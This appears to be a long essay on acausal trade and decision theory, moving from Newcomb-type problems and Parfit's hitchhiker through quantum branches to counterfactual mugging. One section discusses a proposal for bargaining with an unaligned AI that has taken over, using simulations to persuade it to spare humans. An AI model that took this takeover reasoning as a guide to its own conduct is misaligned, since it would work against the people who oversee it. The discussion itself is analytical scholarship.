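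Kment's theory also implies that the twins should send the money, because their program and inputs were settled in advance and guarantee that they make the same choice. This is a causalist argument for cooperating with an agent beyond one's causal reach. But the theory also has the odd implication that two people facing the same predictor, with the same record of success, could have to make opposite choices because one believes in determinism and the other does not.

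### Knowing that someone chose, and knowing what

Suppose one of the twins runs on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and both collect their money on Wednesday. If neither knows what day it is, they have the same inputs and will choose alike. The Tuesday twin's choice is then perfect evidence of what the Monday twin did, even though the Monday twin has already chosen.

Suppose each room has a calendar. Tuesday's copy then learns that the other has already chosen, but not what it chose. The calendar makes the copies' inputs differ, as a lamp announcing the other station's choice would, and the program might contain a rule to take the money whenever the other copy has already chosen. Monday's copy could then predict that Tuesday's copy will take the money whatever Monday's copy does, so it would have no reason to send. If the program ignores the date, the copies still make the same choice.

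Finally, show Tuesday's copy what Monday's copy did.

| What Tuesday's copy knows | Chance the other sent if it sends | Chance the other sent if it takes | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not even the day | 100% | 0% | Sending |
| The other has chosen, and the program ignores dates | 100% | 0% | Sending |
| The other sent | 100% | 100% | Taking |
| The other took | 0% | 0% | Taking |

The two chances are equal only because the result has been observed. A reliable report about the future would also make them equal. *Decision and foreknowledge* discusses a seer whose prophecies are caused by the events they describe. If such a seer told Monday's copy that Tuesday's copy was going to send, Monday's copy would have no evidential reason to send, even though Tuesday's copy had not yet chosen.

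People could play a similar game against themselves. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) describes a thought experiment by Rich Shiffrin and colleagues in which one person makes both players' moves, taking a drug in between that erases short-term memory. When making the second move, the player knows who made the first one but not what it was. A clock showing that time has passed would not spoil the experiment, but a note revealing the first move would.

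### When the prediction reaches the agent

One argument for taking both boxes is that a better-informed friend would advise it. In George Schlesinger's version, which Cavalcanti discusses, the friend can see inside the closed box and wants the chooser to take both boxes whether the closed one is full or empty. It may seem foolish to reject advice from someone who wants the best for you and knows more than you do.

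Cavalcanti answers that the advice gives the chooser no information about the box, because the well-wisher would offer it whatever the box contained. If the well-wisher revealed the contents, the chooser would face a different problem. He could adopt the rule "do the opposite of whatever the predictor expected", which even a simple deterministic program can follow, and any forecast he learned about would then be wrong. Cavalcanti concludes that a Newcomb problem exists only while the relevant facts are hidden from the chooser, even if other people know them.

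He applies this to computer programs, which anyone can predict by running a second copy on the same inputs. A company whose programs might face such predictors would do better if it built them with EDT. A program that could work out its own predicted choice in advance could never be in a Newcomb problem, so it would not do better in such problems.

His conclusion is too strong for agents who don't try to prove the predictor wrong. If a program always does what it is told it will do, any prediction announced to it will come true. A predictor can also safely reveal a forecast of what the agent will do after seeing that forecast.

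### Transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a Newcomb problem of this kind with two transparent boxes. The predictor put $1 million in one box only if she expected the chooser, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 in the other. The chooser sees the million, so he is certain it is there whatever he does. He should therefore take both boxes according to both EDT and CDT.

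Updateless decision theory gives a different answer, because it compares policies using the probabilities the agent had before looking. With a predictor who is 80% accurate and a chooser who always takes the $1,000 when the other box is empty:

EU(leave the $1,000 on seeing the million) = 0.8 × 1,000,000 + 0.2 × 1,000 = $800,200

EU(take both on seeing the million) = 0.2 × 1,001,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = $201,000

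When the chooser sees the million, he learns what the predictor expected, but she still based her forecast on his policy. An updateless agent takes that dependence into account and leaves the $1,000.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't enforce payment, but she can tell whether he is lying 99% of the time. If he values his life at $1,000,000, a policy of paying costs him 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and a policy of not paying costs 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. A causal or evidential agent who cares only about himself is unlikely to be taken to the city, because he would keep the $1,000 once he arrived.

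Critics reply that a man who pays once he has reached the city gives away $1,000 for nothing. This is the earlier dispute about rational dispositions and rational acts, except that here the evidentialist sides with the causalist. Either kind of agent can still get the lift by binding himself in advance to pay. A causal agent that rewrites its own program has reason to make itself honour forecasts made after the rewrite, but not those made before it.

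### Exchange between generations

Someone who leaves a bequest is in the same position as the driver. Suppose a woman owns an orchard beside an oak wood. She could sell the orchard and spend the money, or leave it to her grandchildren and ask them never to cut down the oaks. The orchard will be worth $1,000,000 to them and the timber $1,000. If a court will enforce her will, this is an ordinary causal arrangement, and she doesn't need to predict their character. Without a court, she has to decide whether to leave them the orchard before they decide whether to honor her request.

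She must first care about what happens to the oaks after her death. Suppose that keeping them is worth $400,000 to her and giving up the sale costs her $100,000. If she has no other reason to leave her grandchildren the orchard, she will do so when she is more than 25% confident that they will comply. But her confidence must also depend on what they are really like. If she would have left them the orchard anyway, out of love, their compliance would make no difference to whether they got it, and even an updateless grandchild would have no reason of this kind to spare the oaks.

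The grandchildren already own the orchard when they choose, like the hitchhiker in the city. CDT and EDT therefore give them no reason to repay their grandmother, unless they care about her wishes. Functional and updateless theories give them a reason, provided that her forecast depended on how they make decisions. But she wrote her will before they were born, when she knew little about how they would decide. She knew her own family and how heirs usually behave, so her forecast may have been the same whatever these grandchildren were like.

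Later generations can also read their ancestors' letters and see what they gave, while the ancestors can only guess about their descendants. Knowing what the ancestors gave removes the later generations' evidential reason to cooperate, just as astronomers lose theirs when they see what a distant civilisation chose.

An evidential grandchild may still have a reason to spare the oaks because of her own descendants. If she hopes that they will respect her wishes, respecting her grandmother's wishes gives her some evidence that they will. Her children may also see what she does and copy it, which gives a causal agent a reason too. Neither reason involves a trade with the grandmother, and both would remain if the grandmother had never made a forecast.

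### Games between perfect predictors

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy and the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny have studied games in which every player predicts the others perfectly. Ordinary game theory looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. This definition assumes that if one player had chosen differently, the others would still have made the same choices. Fourny drops that assumption and supposes that the players are rational and predict one another correctly in every possible world. Dupuy calls this "essential prediction".

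Dupuy derives a maxim from it: never do something that would have been impossible if others had anticipated it. A hitchhiker who plans to keep his money breaks this rule, because a driver who anticipated this would have left him in the desert, where he could not have carried out the plan. This rules out a lift without payment. That leaves a lift with payment or no lift, and both people prefer the lift with payment.

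In Fourny's 2017 paper, the prediction happens "in another room" rather than in the past, so the method also covers players who choose without seeing each other's moves. In one example, one player chooses a row and the other a column, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The Nash equilibrium is F and C, which pays 5 and 6. Fourny's method removes outcomes in rounds:

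1. The row player can guarantee at least 5 by choosing F, and the column player can guarantee at least 3 by choosing C. Removing every outcome that gives either player less leaves (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6).
2. Among these, choosing D guarantees the row player 6 and choosing A guarantees the column player 8. Only (6, 8) gives both players that much.

Both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium. If the column player's choice of A were fixed, the row player would switch to F and get 7. But a perfect predictor would have foreseen the switch and not chosen A.

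The two kinds of game correspond to different separations in spacetime. If neither player can see the other's move, the choices could be spacelike separated, whereas a player who responds to the other's move does so in that move's future light cone. The separation determines which moves a player can react to, but in both cases the test for an outcome is whether the players would still bring it about if they had all foreseen it.

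This method leaves some games without a solution and doesn't allow ties between payoffs. Fourny adds that the players need only believe that they predict one another perfectly. This belief is enough to explain how they act, but it doesn't ensure that they benefit. A player who wrongly believes that a stranger can predict him may send a million dollars to someone who takes the $1,000.

### Who reasons first

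In Newcomb's problem, the predictor acts before the chooser, but her act depends on his reasoning because she has to work out what he will conclude before she can decide what to do.

Suppose the chooser has a much faster computer than the predictor and uses it to simulate her before deciding. He then knows what is in the closed box as surely as if it were transparent. If his rule is to take both boxes once he knows what they contain, even a crude predictor can foresee this and leave the closed box empty. Calculation can therefore remove the evidential reason to cooperate, just as observation can.

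The order of reasoning matters most when isolated agents must divide the gains from a trade. Suppose two agents could gain 100 units between them. Each demands a share, and no trade happens if the demands total more than 100. If one agent settles on 80 before considering what the other will do, and the other predicts this, its best response is to ask for 20. The agent that settled first in this sense may live a thousand years after the other, because its advantage comes from the other's prediction, not from when it lives.

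Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it thinks about the other, which creates a commitment race. The race rewards agents for committing when they know least, and if both commit to 80, neither gets anything. An agent could instead commit to accepting a fair share and refusing anything less. But if one agent thinks fairness means equal gains and the other thinks it means gains in proportion to costs, their commitments may still be incompatible, and the later agent cannot send a message back to resolve the conflict.

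## Agents in different branches of a quantum multiverse

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, a person who measures a particle has successors in several branches. The successors share every memory up to the measurement, but on the usual account they cannot affect one another afterward. They seem like better candidates for acausal trade than strangers beyond a cosmic horizon because they start out as the same person.

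### How a measurement divides a quantum state

A qubit is a quantum system that reads either 0 or 1 when someone measures it. Before the measurement, its state can be a superposition of the two:

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

The amplitudes α and β are numbers whose squared sizes add up to 1. The squared size of α, written |α|², is the chance of reading 0. If |α|² is 0.99, an experimenter who measures many such qubits gets 0 about 99 times in 100.

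The basic equation of quantum mechanics never reduces this sum to one of its terms. When a friend measures the qubit, the equation only links her state to the qubit's:

α|0⟩|friend sees 0⟩ + β|1⟩|friend sees 1⟩

Some interpretations add a collapse, which removes one of the terms. On the many-worlds view, both terms remain, and each describes a branch in which the friend has seen one result. The weight of a branch is its squared amplitude, here |α|² or |β|². Blackshaw rejects this view in *Many minds, not many worlds, constitute quantum reality*, but explains it with Schrödinger's cat, whose life depends on a quantum event in a sealed box. The person who opens the box finds a living cat in one branch and a dead cat in another.

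Experimenters can recombine the two terms of a single well-shielded qubit and observe interference between them. They can't do this with a person, because air molecules and light bounce off her and carry away traces of what she is doing, a process called decoherence. If E₀ and E₁ are the states of her surroundings in the two branches, the interference an experimenter could see in the person and qubit alone is proportional to their overlap, ⟨E₀|E₁⟩. The overlap is 1 if the surroundings are the same in both branches and 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable. Each particle that bounces off her multiplies the overlap by a number below 1. Even if that number is 0.99, a thousand particles reduce the overlap to about 0.00004, and the air in a room contains vastly more particles.

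Because decoherence is gradual, there is no exact moment at which one branch becomes two, and no exact number of branches.

### Why linearity seemed to forbid messages

Quantum states change linearly. If U stands for everything that happens during some period, then

U(α|A⟩ + β|B⟩) = αU|A⟩ + βU|B⟩

Each term evolves as it would if the other were absent, so nothing the friend who saw 1 does can change the term with the friend who saw 0. The amplitudes α and β don't change either, so neither friend can increase the weight of her own branch. One branch could affect the other only if somebody brought the two terms back together, which decoherence makes practically impossible in ordinary conditions.

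The argument depends on linearity, which experiments can test. In 1989, the physicist Steven Weinberg proposed a slightly nonlinear version of quantum mechanics so that such experiments would have an alternative to compare with the standard theory. Other physicists soon found that his version would allow people to send instantaneous messages using distant entangled particles. Polchinski (1991) showed that forbidding those messages in a nonlinear theory leads to communication between branches instead, and called a device for such communication an "Everett phone".

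*Unitarity and Causality in Generalized Quantum Mechanics for Non-Chronal Spacetimes* sets out how it would work:

1. An observer measures whether an ion's spin points up or down, which creates two branches.
2. In the "up" branch she leaves the ion alone. In the "down" branch she either leaves it alone or flips its spin.
3. In the "up" branch she measures the ion again. The probabilities of the results depend on whether she flipped the spin in the "down" branch.

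The observer who got "up" could therefore learn something about what her counterpart did. According to *Causality Violation and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2014), the outcome of an experiment could depend on what the experimenter would have done if an earlier result had been different.

Physicists have found several reasons to doubt that anyone could build an Everett phone. Mielnik argues in *Comments on* Polchinski's paper that the proposed recipe doesn't produce a nonlinear theory free of faster-than-light messages. In the nonlinear model of *A natural cure for causality violations in Newton-Schrödinger equation* (2018), branches affect each other, but a built-in loss of predictability severely limits communication between branches that differ in the position of a large object. There are also so many branches, each with such a small amplitude, that one would naively expect any effect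 to be heavily diluted.

More fundamentally, there is no sign that nature is nonlinear in this way. *One World, One Reality, and the Everett Relative State Interpretation* (2009) found no evidence of such nonlinearity, and *Non-linearities in the quantum multiverse* (2012) notes that experiments have set strict limits on any nonlinear terms.

### Violaris's protocol

In *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches*, Violaris (2026) argues that observers in different branches can exchange messages even if quantum mechanics is exactly linear. The argument uses a "Wigner's friend" thought experiment, in which the physicist Eugene Wigner stands outside a sealed laboratory and has complete quantum control of everything in it, including his friend. Decoherence then no longer isolates the branches from each other, because Wigner can undo it.

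The friend measures a qubit that is equally likely to read 0 or 1. She goes into room 0 if she sees 0 and room 1 if she sees 1, looks around, and thinks of a message. Suppose she thinks of "ash" in room 0 and "elm" in room 1. Each column of the table follows one of the two terms in the quantum state.

| Step | Term that starts with 0 | Term that starts with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The friend measures the qubit and enters a room | Room 0, no message yet | Room 1, no message yet |
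| She thinks of a message | Room 0, remembers "ash" | Room 1, remembers "elm" |
| She writes it down | Paper reads "ash" | Paper reads "elm" |
| Wigner runs her thinking backwards but leaves the paper alone | Room 0, no memory of a message, paper reads "ash" | Room 1, no memory of a message, paper reads "elm" |
| Wigner swaps the qubit's value, the room and the friend's memory of the result | Room 1, no memory of a message, paper reads "ash" | Room 0, no memory of a message, paper reads "elm" |
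| Wigner runs her thinking forwards again | Room 1, remembers "elm", paper reads "ash" | Room 0, remembers "ash", paper reads "elm" |

At the end, each friend remembers thinking of her own message and finds the other's on the paper in front of her.

Wigner needs the reversal because he has to know exactly how the two friends differ before he can swap them. Once they have looked around their rooms and had different thoughts, he no longer knows this. Running their thoughts backwards returns both friends to the moment they entered. They then differ only in the result they saw and the room they are in, and Wigner arranged that difference himself.

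He must know the physical process by which the friend thinks, but he never has to read the messages, just as someone can run a program forwards and backwards without looking at its output.

Violaris proves that no fixed operation can swap every pair of messages while leaving the friends where they are, though such a swap would be simpler. If both friends wrote "ash", the operation would have to leave "ash" unchanged, but if one wrote "ash" and the other "elm", it would have to change "ash" to "elm". It cannot do both, so Wigner would have to know the messages already to choose an operation that swaps them.

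In an earlier form of the protocol, circulating by January 2026, only the friend in room 1 wrote a message. Wigner then cleared it from her memory and made the swap, which left her with a blank sheet and no memory of what she had written. Violaris replaced this form because composing a message changes much more in a brain than the memory of the words, so clearing that memory alone would leave differences that Wigner couldn't specify.

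Two groups ran the earlier form as a circuit on quantum computers. *Inter-branch message transfer on superconducting quantum processors* (2026) used messages of up to 32 bits, and *Wigner's Friend as a Circuit* (2026) used a minimal version on IBM hardware. The "friend" is a small set of qubits and has no thoughts to reverse. These runs measured how well the machines carry out the operations and were not meant to show which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right.

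### Does anything cross between the branches?

Violaris identifies each branch by its room number, and by that label "elm" has moved from branch 1 to branch 0. But in the table "elm" stays in the right-hand column throughout, and the friend in that column changes.

Linearity implies that each column would be the same if the other didn't exist. Suppose Wigner prepares the qubit so that it is certain to read 1, which means there is only one branch. The friend enters room 1 and writes "elm". Wigner then reverses her thinking, makes the swap and runs her thinking forwards. The friend is now in room 0, remembers thinking of "ash" and is holding a paper that reads "elm". There was never a counterpart in another branch, but she could easily believe that the paper came from one.

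Scott Aaronson, a specialist in quantum computing, makes the related objection that no information moves between worlds, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Сигнал із паралельної реальності*, which relays a report in *Popular Mechanics*. Instead, the observer who wrote the message is replaced in her branch by a copy who didn't write it. The report describes the protocol's earlier, memory-erasing form, but the objection applies equally to the later one, in which the replacement remembers writing something else.

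Violaris acknowledges that the swap might be turning each friend into the other, and says that the two descriptions can't be told apart at this level of abstraction. On either description, someone who experienced room 1 wrote "elm", and someone who experiences room 0 reads it. If the friend in room 1 had written "fir" instead, the friend in room 0 would read "fir". Whether one friend has causally affected the other therefore depends on whether the reader is the same person who first entered room 0. If she is, she has received a message from someone else, but if Wigner made her out of the friend from room 1, she is reading a note left by her own predecessor.

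The single-branch case also weakens Violaris's suggestion that the protocol could test whether other branches are real. The argument is that if the paper contains a new mathematical proof the reader didn't devise, her counterpart must have existed, because only a thinking agent can create such knowledge. But the reader would find the same proof if there were only one branch, because the friend wrote it in that laboratory before Wigner reversed her thoughts, so finding it doesn't show that a second branch exists.

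The protocol doesn't increase the weight of a message either. Suppose the qubit has a 99% chance of reading 0. "Ash" has a weight of 0.99 and "elm" a weight of 0.01, both before and after the swap. The friends exchange weights, so the friend in room 0 goes from 0.99 to 0.01, but someone reads "elm" only in a branch of weight 0.01. No operation that doesn't act on the paper can change either message's weight. Violaris leaves open whether Wigner could redistribute the weights in some other way, and whether the friends could hold a continuous conversation.

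### Branches that nobody controls

No one can do to ordinary branches what Wigner did in the laboratory. To reverse what someone on Earth did one second ago, Wigner would need to recover the light that has bounced off her since. Some of that light has escaped into space and is now 300,000 kilometres away, and nothing that sets out now can catch it. He would also need to know every way the two branches differ. In the laboratory, he knew this only because he had prepared the difference and undone everything that followed from it.

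The protocol does not enable the "multiverse arbitrage" that press reports have linked it to, in which people would get rich by using information such as share prices from other branches. Fraza's *Фізики запропонували експеримент для зв’язку з мультивсесвітом* (2026) explains that the receiver cannot choose what to learn, the controller never sees the message, and human brains are not in the kind of controlled superposition that the protocol needs.

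A mind running on a quantum computer might be able to interact with minds in other branches. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* describes a proposal by David Deutsch that would let branches interact long after a measurement, provided that someone has a quantum computer able to simulate human-level intelligence. Two such minds might eventually exchange messages in Violaris's sense. Other agents in different branches are as isolated from each other as galaxies on opposite sides of an event horizon, so they can cooperate only on the basis of what each can predict about the other.

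### Near-copies that drift apart

Agents can predict each other more easily across branches than across distant regions of space, because branches share a past up to the point where they split. The sceptic objected that distant civilisations have no such past to correlate their choices. An agent can start from her own memory to work out what her counterparts in other branches are like, whereas a duplicate in an infinite space resembles her only by coincidence and could be anywhere.

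Just after the split, the successors differ in little more than the result they saw. If they base their decisions on that result, as someone might on a coin toss, they may choose differently. Otherwise they will normally reason their way to the same choice.

Random events in the brain could disturb this match, but they would have to be very influential to destroy it. Suppose that both successors lean the same way, that neither yet knows which way, and that noise independently reverses each one's choice with probability e. If p is the chance that the other sends when this one sends, and q the chance that the other sends when this one doesn't, then

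p − q = (1 − 2e)²

With a 10% chance of reversal, the difference is 0.64. With a 45% chance, it is 0.01, still ten times the threshold in the twins' game. An evidential decision theorist with those stakes would stop cooperating only if noise reversed more than about 48% of choices.

The passage of time is a greater threat to the match, because small differences grow. Which child a couple conceives can depend on a delay of seconds, so branches that split before a person's birth will mostly contain no counterpart of her. After two centuries, the two populations may have few or no people in common, though they would still share their earlier history and many institutions. If the branches split before humans evolved, their inhabitants may have no more in common than two alien species.

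Near-copies in different branches make poor trading partners, as duplicates in an infinite space do, because a trade needs agents who want different things. Their values usually take time to diverge, and the correlation between their choices weakens in the meantime.

An agent who cares about both branches can avoid relying on this correlation by binding her successors to a joint policy before the split, as settlers might before they lose contact.

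### What a branch of low weight can buy

Suppose two branches have 100 units of resources each. The heavy branch has a weight of 0.99, and its people want libraries. The light branch has a weight of 0.01, and its people want telescopes. Each group cares about its own goal in both branches and multiplies the value of what happens in a branch by that branch's weight.

If the people in the light branch spend everything on libraries, this is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 weighted unit to the people in the heavy branch. In a one-for-one trade they owe the same amount in telescopes. If x is the number of units they spend,

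0.99x = 0.01 × 100, so x ≈ 1.01

By giving up everything it has, the light branch buys about 1% of the heavy branch's resources.

| Weight of the light branch | Share of the heavy branch's resources it can buy | Units it must give up for one unit in the heavy branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1.01% | 99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 999,999 |

If a unit is always worth the same to both sides, neither gains from trading at these rates, because the light branch gives up 1 weighted unit of telescopes and gets 1 back. A gain is possible if one side has diminishing returns. For instance, people in the light branch might care far more about the first telescope in each branch than about the hundredth in their own. They would then be willing to give up many telescopes at home for one in the heavy branch.

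The example also assumes that branch weight measures how much a branch matters. An agent has to use weight to predict her own observations, because predictions based on other probabilities will fail. One contribution to *the quantum amplitude argument against ethics deduplication* points out that altruistic ethics has no such check. Nothing would go visibly wrong for someone who cared about a light branch as much as a heavy one. However, she couldn't count the branches and treat each as equally important, because decoherence doesn't divide the world into a definite number of them.

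A more general doubt is whether decisions matter at all in a multiverse whose total contents are fixed. On the many-worlds view, though, an agent's decision at least gives evidence about the total weight of the branches where people like her make the same choice.

### Bargains with branches where AI took over

Branches that split recently could still contain agents with very different values if the split determined who controls the future. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a bargain between branches where humanity keeps control of advanced AI and branches where an AI with other goals takes over. Humans who kept control would run many simulations of young AIs on the verge of taking over. Any simulated AI that spared the humans, and rewrote itself so that it would never harm them, would get 10 real planets to use as it liked.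 An AI that really had taken over couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation, so it would have a reason to give up one planet, Earth, for a good chance of 10. Even a causal decision theorist could accept this reasoning, because if the AI is in a simulation, its behaviour causes it to get the planets. Matolcsi considers the scheme essentially the same as acausal trade between the branches, in which the successful humans give up planets so that the unsuccessful ones survive.

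Nate Soares, a co-author of *Functional Decision Theory*, has made three objections, which Matolcsi quotes and answers:

- The successful branches may have almost no weight. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may only be unsure which way the outcome is already determined, and that is different from thinking that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, its branches have a weight of about 1 in 4 × 10²², and everything in them might not buy a single star. Matolcsi replies that the chance is not that low, and that the payers need only come from a civilisation similar to ours, which could have split off 200 years ago.
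- The survivors would have to guess what the AI in another branch wanted, and there may be as many possible goals as there are failed branches. Matolcsi answers that people who run a simulation can see what the AI in it wants.
- The survivors may prefer to spend their planets on themselves. Matolcsi expects that at least some people would pay to save others like their own friends and children, and promises to be one of them.

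The objection about weight is the most serious. By the arithmetic in the libraries and telescopes example, an AI that values every planet equally should give up one planet in its own branches for 10 in the human-controlled branches only if those branches have more than a tenth of the weight of its own. If they have a hundredth, the humans would have to offer more than 100 planets, which a civilisation with billions of galaxies could easily do. If they have 1 part in 4 × 10²², it probably couldn't offer enough. Counting branches that split off earlier may add more survivors, but it also adds more failed branches for them to rescue, and the people in those branches would be strangers to them.

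## Merely possible agents and universes that contain every possibility

People in a branch of very low weight still exist, so they can give and receive help. Some writers on decision theory also consider agents who don't exist but would have existed if some event had gone differently. No separation could be more complete. Even so, updateless decision theory (UDT) can advise an agent to accept a loss for the sake of a benefit that would have arisen only if the event had gone differently.

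### Paying after a lost coin toss

The standard case comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a post on LessWrong. Omega, an honest being that predicts people's choices perfectly, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She had never heard of the game and will never meet Omega again.

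| Her policy | If heads | If tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | Gains $10,000 | Loses $100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A policy of paying earns ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 on average. Even if Omega's predictions are right only with probability a, paying still does better on average than refusing whenever a is above 50.5%.

If the agent had known about the game before the toss, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay. Causal and evidential agents would both have signed it. But she learns of the game only after she has lost, and each theory must then be applied to her choice of whether to pay the $100.

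An evidential agent uses probabilities conditional on everything she knows, including the result of the toss. Paying is no evidence that the coin landed heads, because she knows that it landed tails:

EU(pay | tails) = −$100

EU(refuse | tails) = $0

A causal agent gets the same figures, because she can't affect the coin. An updateless agent compares policies using the probabilities from before the toss, so she still gives the $10,000 a probability of one half, and she pays. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same three verdicts, and explains that the updateless agent pays because her decision influences both the heads and tails branches.

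This is harder to accept than paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the hitchhiker has already had his lift when he pays. Here, the people who hand over $100 never receive anything, since the $10,000 goes only to people who never have to pay.

In a postscript, Nesov makes the coin deterministic, so that it lands the same way in nearly all the branch weight under the many-worlds interpretation. Otherwise, the coin could land heads in another branch, and the $10,000 might be real there. With the deterministic coin, the agent pays for something that, as far as she cares, never happens anywhere.

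### Is there a reason to pay?

One commenter argued that an agent who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when the time comes. This is the earlier argument about dispositions and acts, but it has less support here because the disposition has not benefited this agent. She can agree that the disposition was good to have before the toss and still ask why she should act on it now.

Another commenter offered an everyday version. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left. A man is out when the sellers call, so his neighbour buys one for him for $100, and it loses. Many people would say that the man owes his neighbour $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 at the time. But they will remain neighbours, which gives the man an ordinary causal reason to pay. It's also unclear whether the neighbour would have kept the prize from someone he expected not to repay him.

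Intuitions about a repeated game are also poor evidence about a game that happens once. According to LessWrong's newer entry on the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if Omega regularly makes such offers. Paying today can then improve the agent's chance of winning next time, so even a causal agent might pay.

In a symmetrical variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who would pay in both cases gains $9,900 however the coin lands, and one who would refuse in both gets nothing. So an agent's actual payoff can depend on what she would have done in a situation that never arose. An evidential agent can accept this too. If she reasons alike in the two cases, paying on tails is evidence that she would have paid on heads, and the reward is real money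 that she is about to receive. The variant doesn't show that she should pay when, as in the original, the reward exists only in the case that never arose.

An updateless agent also has to consider which other predictors she might have met. One commenter invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose that a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Before she opens it, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Another commenter replied that once Omega has appeared, its existence is almost certain, while No-mega remains a remote possibility. But a strictly updateless agent can't use Omega's appearance to revise her probabilities. She needs to have thought from the start that she was more likely to meet an Omega than a No-mega, and it's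 hard to see what evidence would support either estimate for such a strange offer.

### When the toss is a fact of arithmetic

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega says the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, which is even, and therefore asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent who would have given up $100 on learning that it was even.

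The digit is even in every possible world, whereas a coin that landed tails could have landed heads. The "impossible possible worlds" at the end of LessWrong's list of separations between trading partners involve cases like the digit. Someone who hasn't calculated it has to treat both odd and even as open, and can sensibly bet on it at even odds. The "world" in which it is odd represents half of her uncertainty and doesn't have to exist in any other sense.

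Using impossible worlds to represent ignorance is harmless, but it is disputed whether an agent should keep giving them weight after she learns the answer. One argument for doing so involves a program that has to write its own successor before it can calculate the digit. The successor will be able to calculate it, and will then meet Omega. Making the successor pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If both are equally likely, the bet has an expected value of $4,950, so the program writes a successor that will pay despite knowing that the digit is even. This shows what the first program has reason to write, but leaves open whether the successor, if it could choose freely, would have any reason of its own to pay.

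Omega's prediction is also harder to define than it was for the coin. Suppose the game uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, so the agent is on the winning side. Omega has to work out what she would have done if the digit had been even. Running her program unchanged won't help, because it will find that the digit is odd. In Nesov's version, Omega inserts "even" where the program uses the result of its calculation of the digit's parity, and sees whether the altered program pays.

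A commenter asked how this would work if the fact were that 1 is odd. A digit of pi has little to do with the rest of what an agent knows, so Omega can change it without disturbing much else. Changing whether 1 is odd would affect almost all of her arithmetic. The commenter argued that there is no objective answer to what she would do if 1 were even, since it would depend on how Omega made the change. Nesov thought the two cases differed only in how far the change would spread.

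Omega can find out what she would do if she were told that the digit was even, by giving a copy of her a false report. This test doesn't work if she checks the digit herself. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* points out that if the digit is odd, there is no fact about what she would have done after correctly verifying that it was even. The logical game is therefore well defined only for an agent who takes someone's word for the digit or allows that her calculation may be wrong.

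That second possibility can give a more ordinary reason to pay. If Omega predicts by running an altered copy, an agent who has just calculated "even" can't tell whether the digit really is even or whether she is the copy. If she is the copy, paying wins $10,000 for the original. If she thinks the two equally likely and cares about the original's money, she expects paying to gain the original $4,950. Even a causal agent would then pay, but she would be paying to benefit a real agent, the original, rather than a merely possible one.

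### Trading with people who never existed

In Nesov's games, the person who pays is also the person who would have won, but a trade with counterfactual people is between different people. Suppose a ship can create either of two peoples on an empty planet, and a deterministic coin toss decides which. The painters would want murals and the musicians would want concert halls. Each people would value what it wants no matter who builds it and no matter which people exists. Whichever people is created gets 100 units of resources. Spending x units on murals is worth √x to the painters, and spending x units on concert halls is worth √x to the musicians.

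| Policy of both peoples | Value to musicians if they exist | Value to musicians if the painters exist instead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend all 100 units on what they want themselves | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Spend 64 units on that and 36 on what the others want | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The painters' figures are the same with the names swapped. Averaged over the two outcomes, both peoples do better by sharing. Each people can use the ship's records to work out what the other would have wanted, so prediction isn't the difficulty.

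Suppose the toss creates the musicians. Sharing reduces what they have from 10 to 8, and nobody anywhere has built them a concert hall in return. The painters don't exist, so nobody has gained from the murals and the musicians have no trading partner.

The musicians also can't say they are keeping to a bargain they would once have accepted, because nobody with their values existed before the toss. The agent in counterfactual mugging has this reason, since she existed before her toss and would have welcomed the game then. UDT needs only a starting probability for each outcome, whether or not anyone existed beforehand. But the musicians can fairly ask why they should be guided by the probabilities of a standpoint that none of them ever occupied.

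LessWrong's entry on acausal trade defends concern for those who may not exist by pointing out that people already have it. They get upset when they hear that someone has destroyed an ancient artefact, even if other reports suggest that it never existed, and they become attached to characters in novels. The artefact example involves uncertainty, which an agent can treat like any other risk. If a partner has a 1% chance of existing, the agent can multiply the value of helping them by 0.01, and an evidential agent may still find a trade worthwhile. The musicians, however, know that the painters don't exist.

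Attachment to fictional characters comes closer, but it gives only weak support. Adams (1974) grants in *Theories of Actuality* that the sorrows of a fictitious character may move us, but adds that we don't really think it bad that evils occur in a world that isn't actual. A reader may weep over a character's suffering without giving up a third of their income to prevent it.

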